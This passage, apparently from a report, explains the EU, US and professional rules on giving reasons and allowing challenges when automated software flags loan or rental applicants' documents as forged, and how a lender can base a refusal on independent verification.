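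The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to state the system's accuracy level in the instructions for use. They must design the system to keep records automatically and to let the people overseeing it stay aware of automation bias and override its output. These duties would have helped with several of the failures described earlier, including missing records and accuracy claims without a false rejection rate. But a stated accuracy level does not show that the system has passed an independent test.

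These duties have also been delayed. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so an applicant might argue that it already applies. The counterargument is that the right depends on a system being high-risk, and lawmakers also postponed the rules for classifying systems. Counting on this right before the end of 2027 would be unwise.

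### Refused credit in the United States

For decades, US law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. Citing internal policy or a failure to reach the required score isn't enough.

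A lender's refusal that read "our software marked your statement suspicious" would probably be inadequate, since it gives a result without its basis. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, took the position in a 2022 circular that a lender can't excuse itself by saying its algorithm is too complex or opaque to understand. The Bureau added in 2023 that a lender can't pick the nearest reason from the Bureau's sample form if it isn't the real one.

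But under the regulation's official commentary, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The sample form includes "unable to verify income", which a lender could accurately give as a reason even if the only problem was that software had flagged a payslip as forged. The applicant would learn that the problem concerned her income, but not that her payslip had been flagged, so she might send the same payslip again and receive the same answer.

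Congress put the duty to give reasons in the Act, so it doesn't depend on the Bureau's circulars. Those are only guidance, and the Bureau has withdrawn much of its earlier guidance since 2025. The amendments to Regulation B that the Bureau proposed in November 2025 concerned discrimination and would not change the duty. Applicants can also sue lenders, so the duty can be enforced even when the Bureau doesn't act.

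Tenants have less protection. Renting a home usually isn't credit, so a landlord whose system marks an application "Denied: Edited Docs" may owe no statement of reasons under these rules. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, however, a landlord who refuses someone because of a consumer report must name the company that supplied it and tell the applicant that she can dispute its accuracy. Whether a document-checking company's verdict is a consumer report depends on what the company does and how the landlord uses the result.

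### Professional and technical standards

Forensic standards mainly govern how an expert reports a conclusion. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes published its *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* in 2015. An expert who follows it considers at least two competing explanations, such as "Mr Jones wrote the letter" and "somebody else wrote it", and reports the likelihood ratio between them. The expert doesn't report the probability that Mr Jones wrote the letter, because that also depends on evidence outside the laboratory.

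The guideline includes a verbal scale for these ratios. A ratio between 2 and 10 is "weak support", and one between 100 and 1,000 is "moderately strong support". The flag on the scanned bank statement, with a ratio of 7, would provide only weak support for forgery, while Incode's "forged" verdict on an identity card, with a ratio of about 144, would provide moderately strong support. The labels "suspicious" and "forged" don't convey this difference. A vendor could adopt the scale without revealing how its software works.

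ISO 21043 is an international series of standards for the whole forensic process, from collecting items to reporting. The parts on analysis, interpretation and reporting appeared in 2025. The series should make it easier for a lawyer to ask what an expert compared and how she got from the observations to her opinion. Like the European guideline, it binds only those who adopt it or are required to follow it by a contract, regulator or accreditation body, so a bank's fraud department can ignore both unless one of these conditions applies.

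The FIDO Alliance's certification scheme tests reliability directly, but it doesn't require the software to give reasons, and it offers no appeal to people who are wrongly rejected. The scheme covers only certain identity documents, so a lender can't use a certificate as evidence that the same company's product works on bank statements.

The 2025 edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, requires a documented complaints process that people can easily find and use to contest results. Human staff must be available to override an algorithm's decisions. The guidelines apply to US federal agencies' online services, and other organisations follow them by choice. These requirements would have helped the Zopa customer whose passport photographs the system rejected, if they had applied to Zopa.

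### When the law requires reasons that the system can't give

A lender who must give an applicant reasons but has only an unexplained verdict can't solve the problem by asking another model to write an explanation. An explanation unrelated to why the document was flagged would not satisfy *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which concerns the principles actually applied, or Regulation B, which requires the real reasons for a refusal. An official who reads only the letter to the applicant, and doesn't have the system tested, couldn't tell that the explanation was unrelated.

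A lender can sometimes avoid relying on an unexplained verdict by basing the decision on other evidence. Suppose the software flags an applicant's March bank statement, and the loan officer asks the bank to confirm it. If the bank reports a closing balance £1,000 lower than the one on the statement, and the applicant can't explain the difference, the lender can refuse the loan for that reason. The reason is specific and true, and the applicant can contest it by obtaining her own records. Nobody needs to know why the software flagged the statement. The lender may still have to disclose that it used the software, but it no longer has to defend the software's verdict as proof of forgery.

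This works only if the check decides the matter. If the bank doesn't reply and the lender refuses the loan because of the flag, "unable to verify income" is partly accurate but conceals the flag's role. In that case, the letter suggested in the last section, which asks the applicant to have her bank confirm the March balance, should also disclose that automated software raised the concern.
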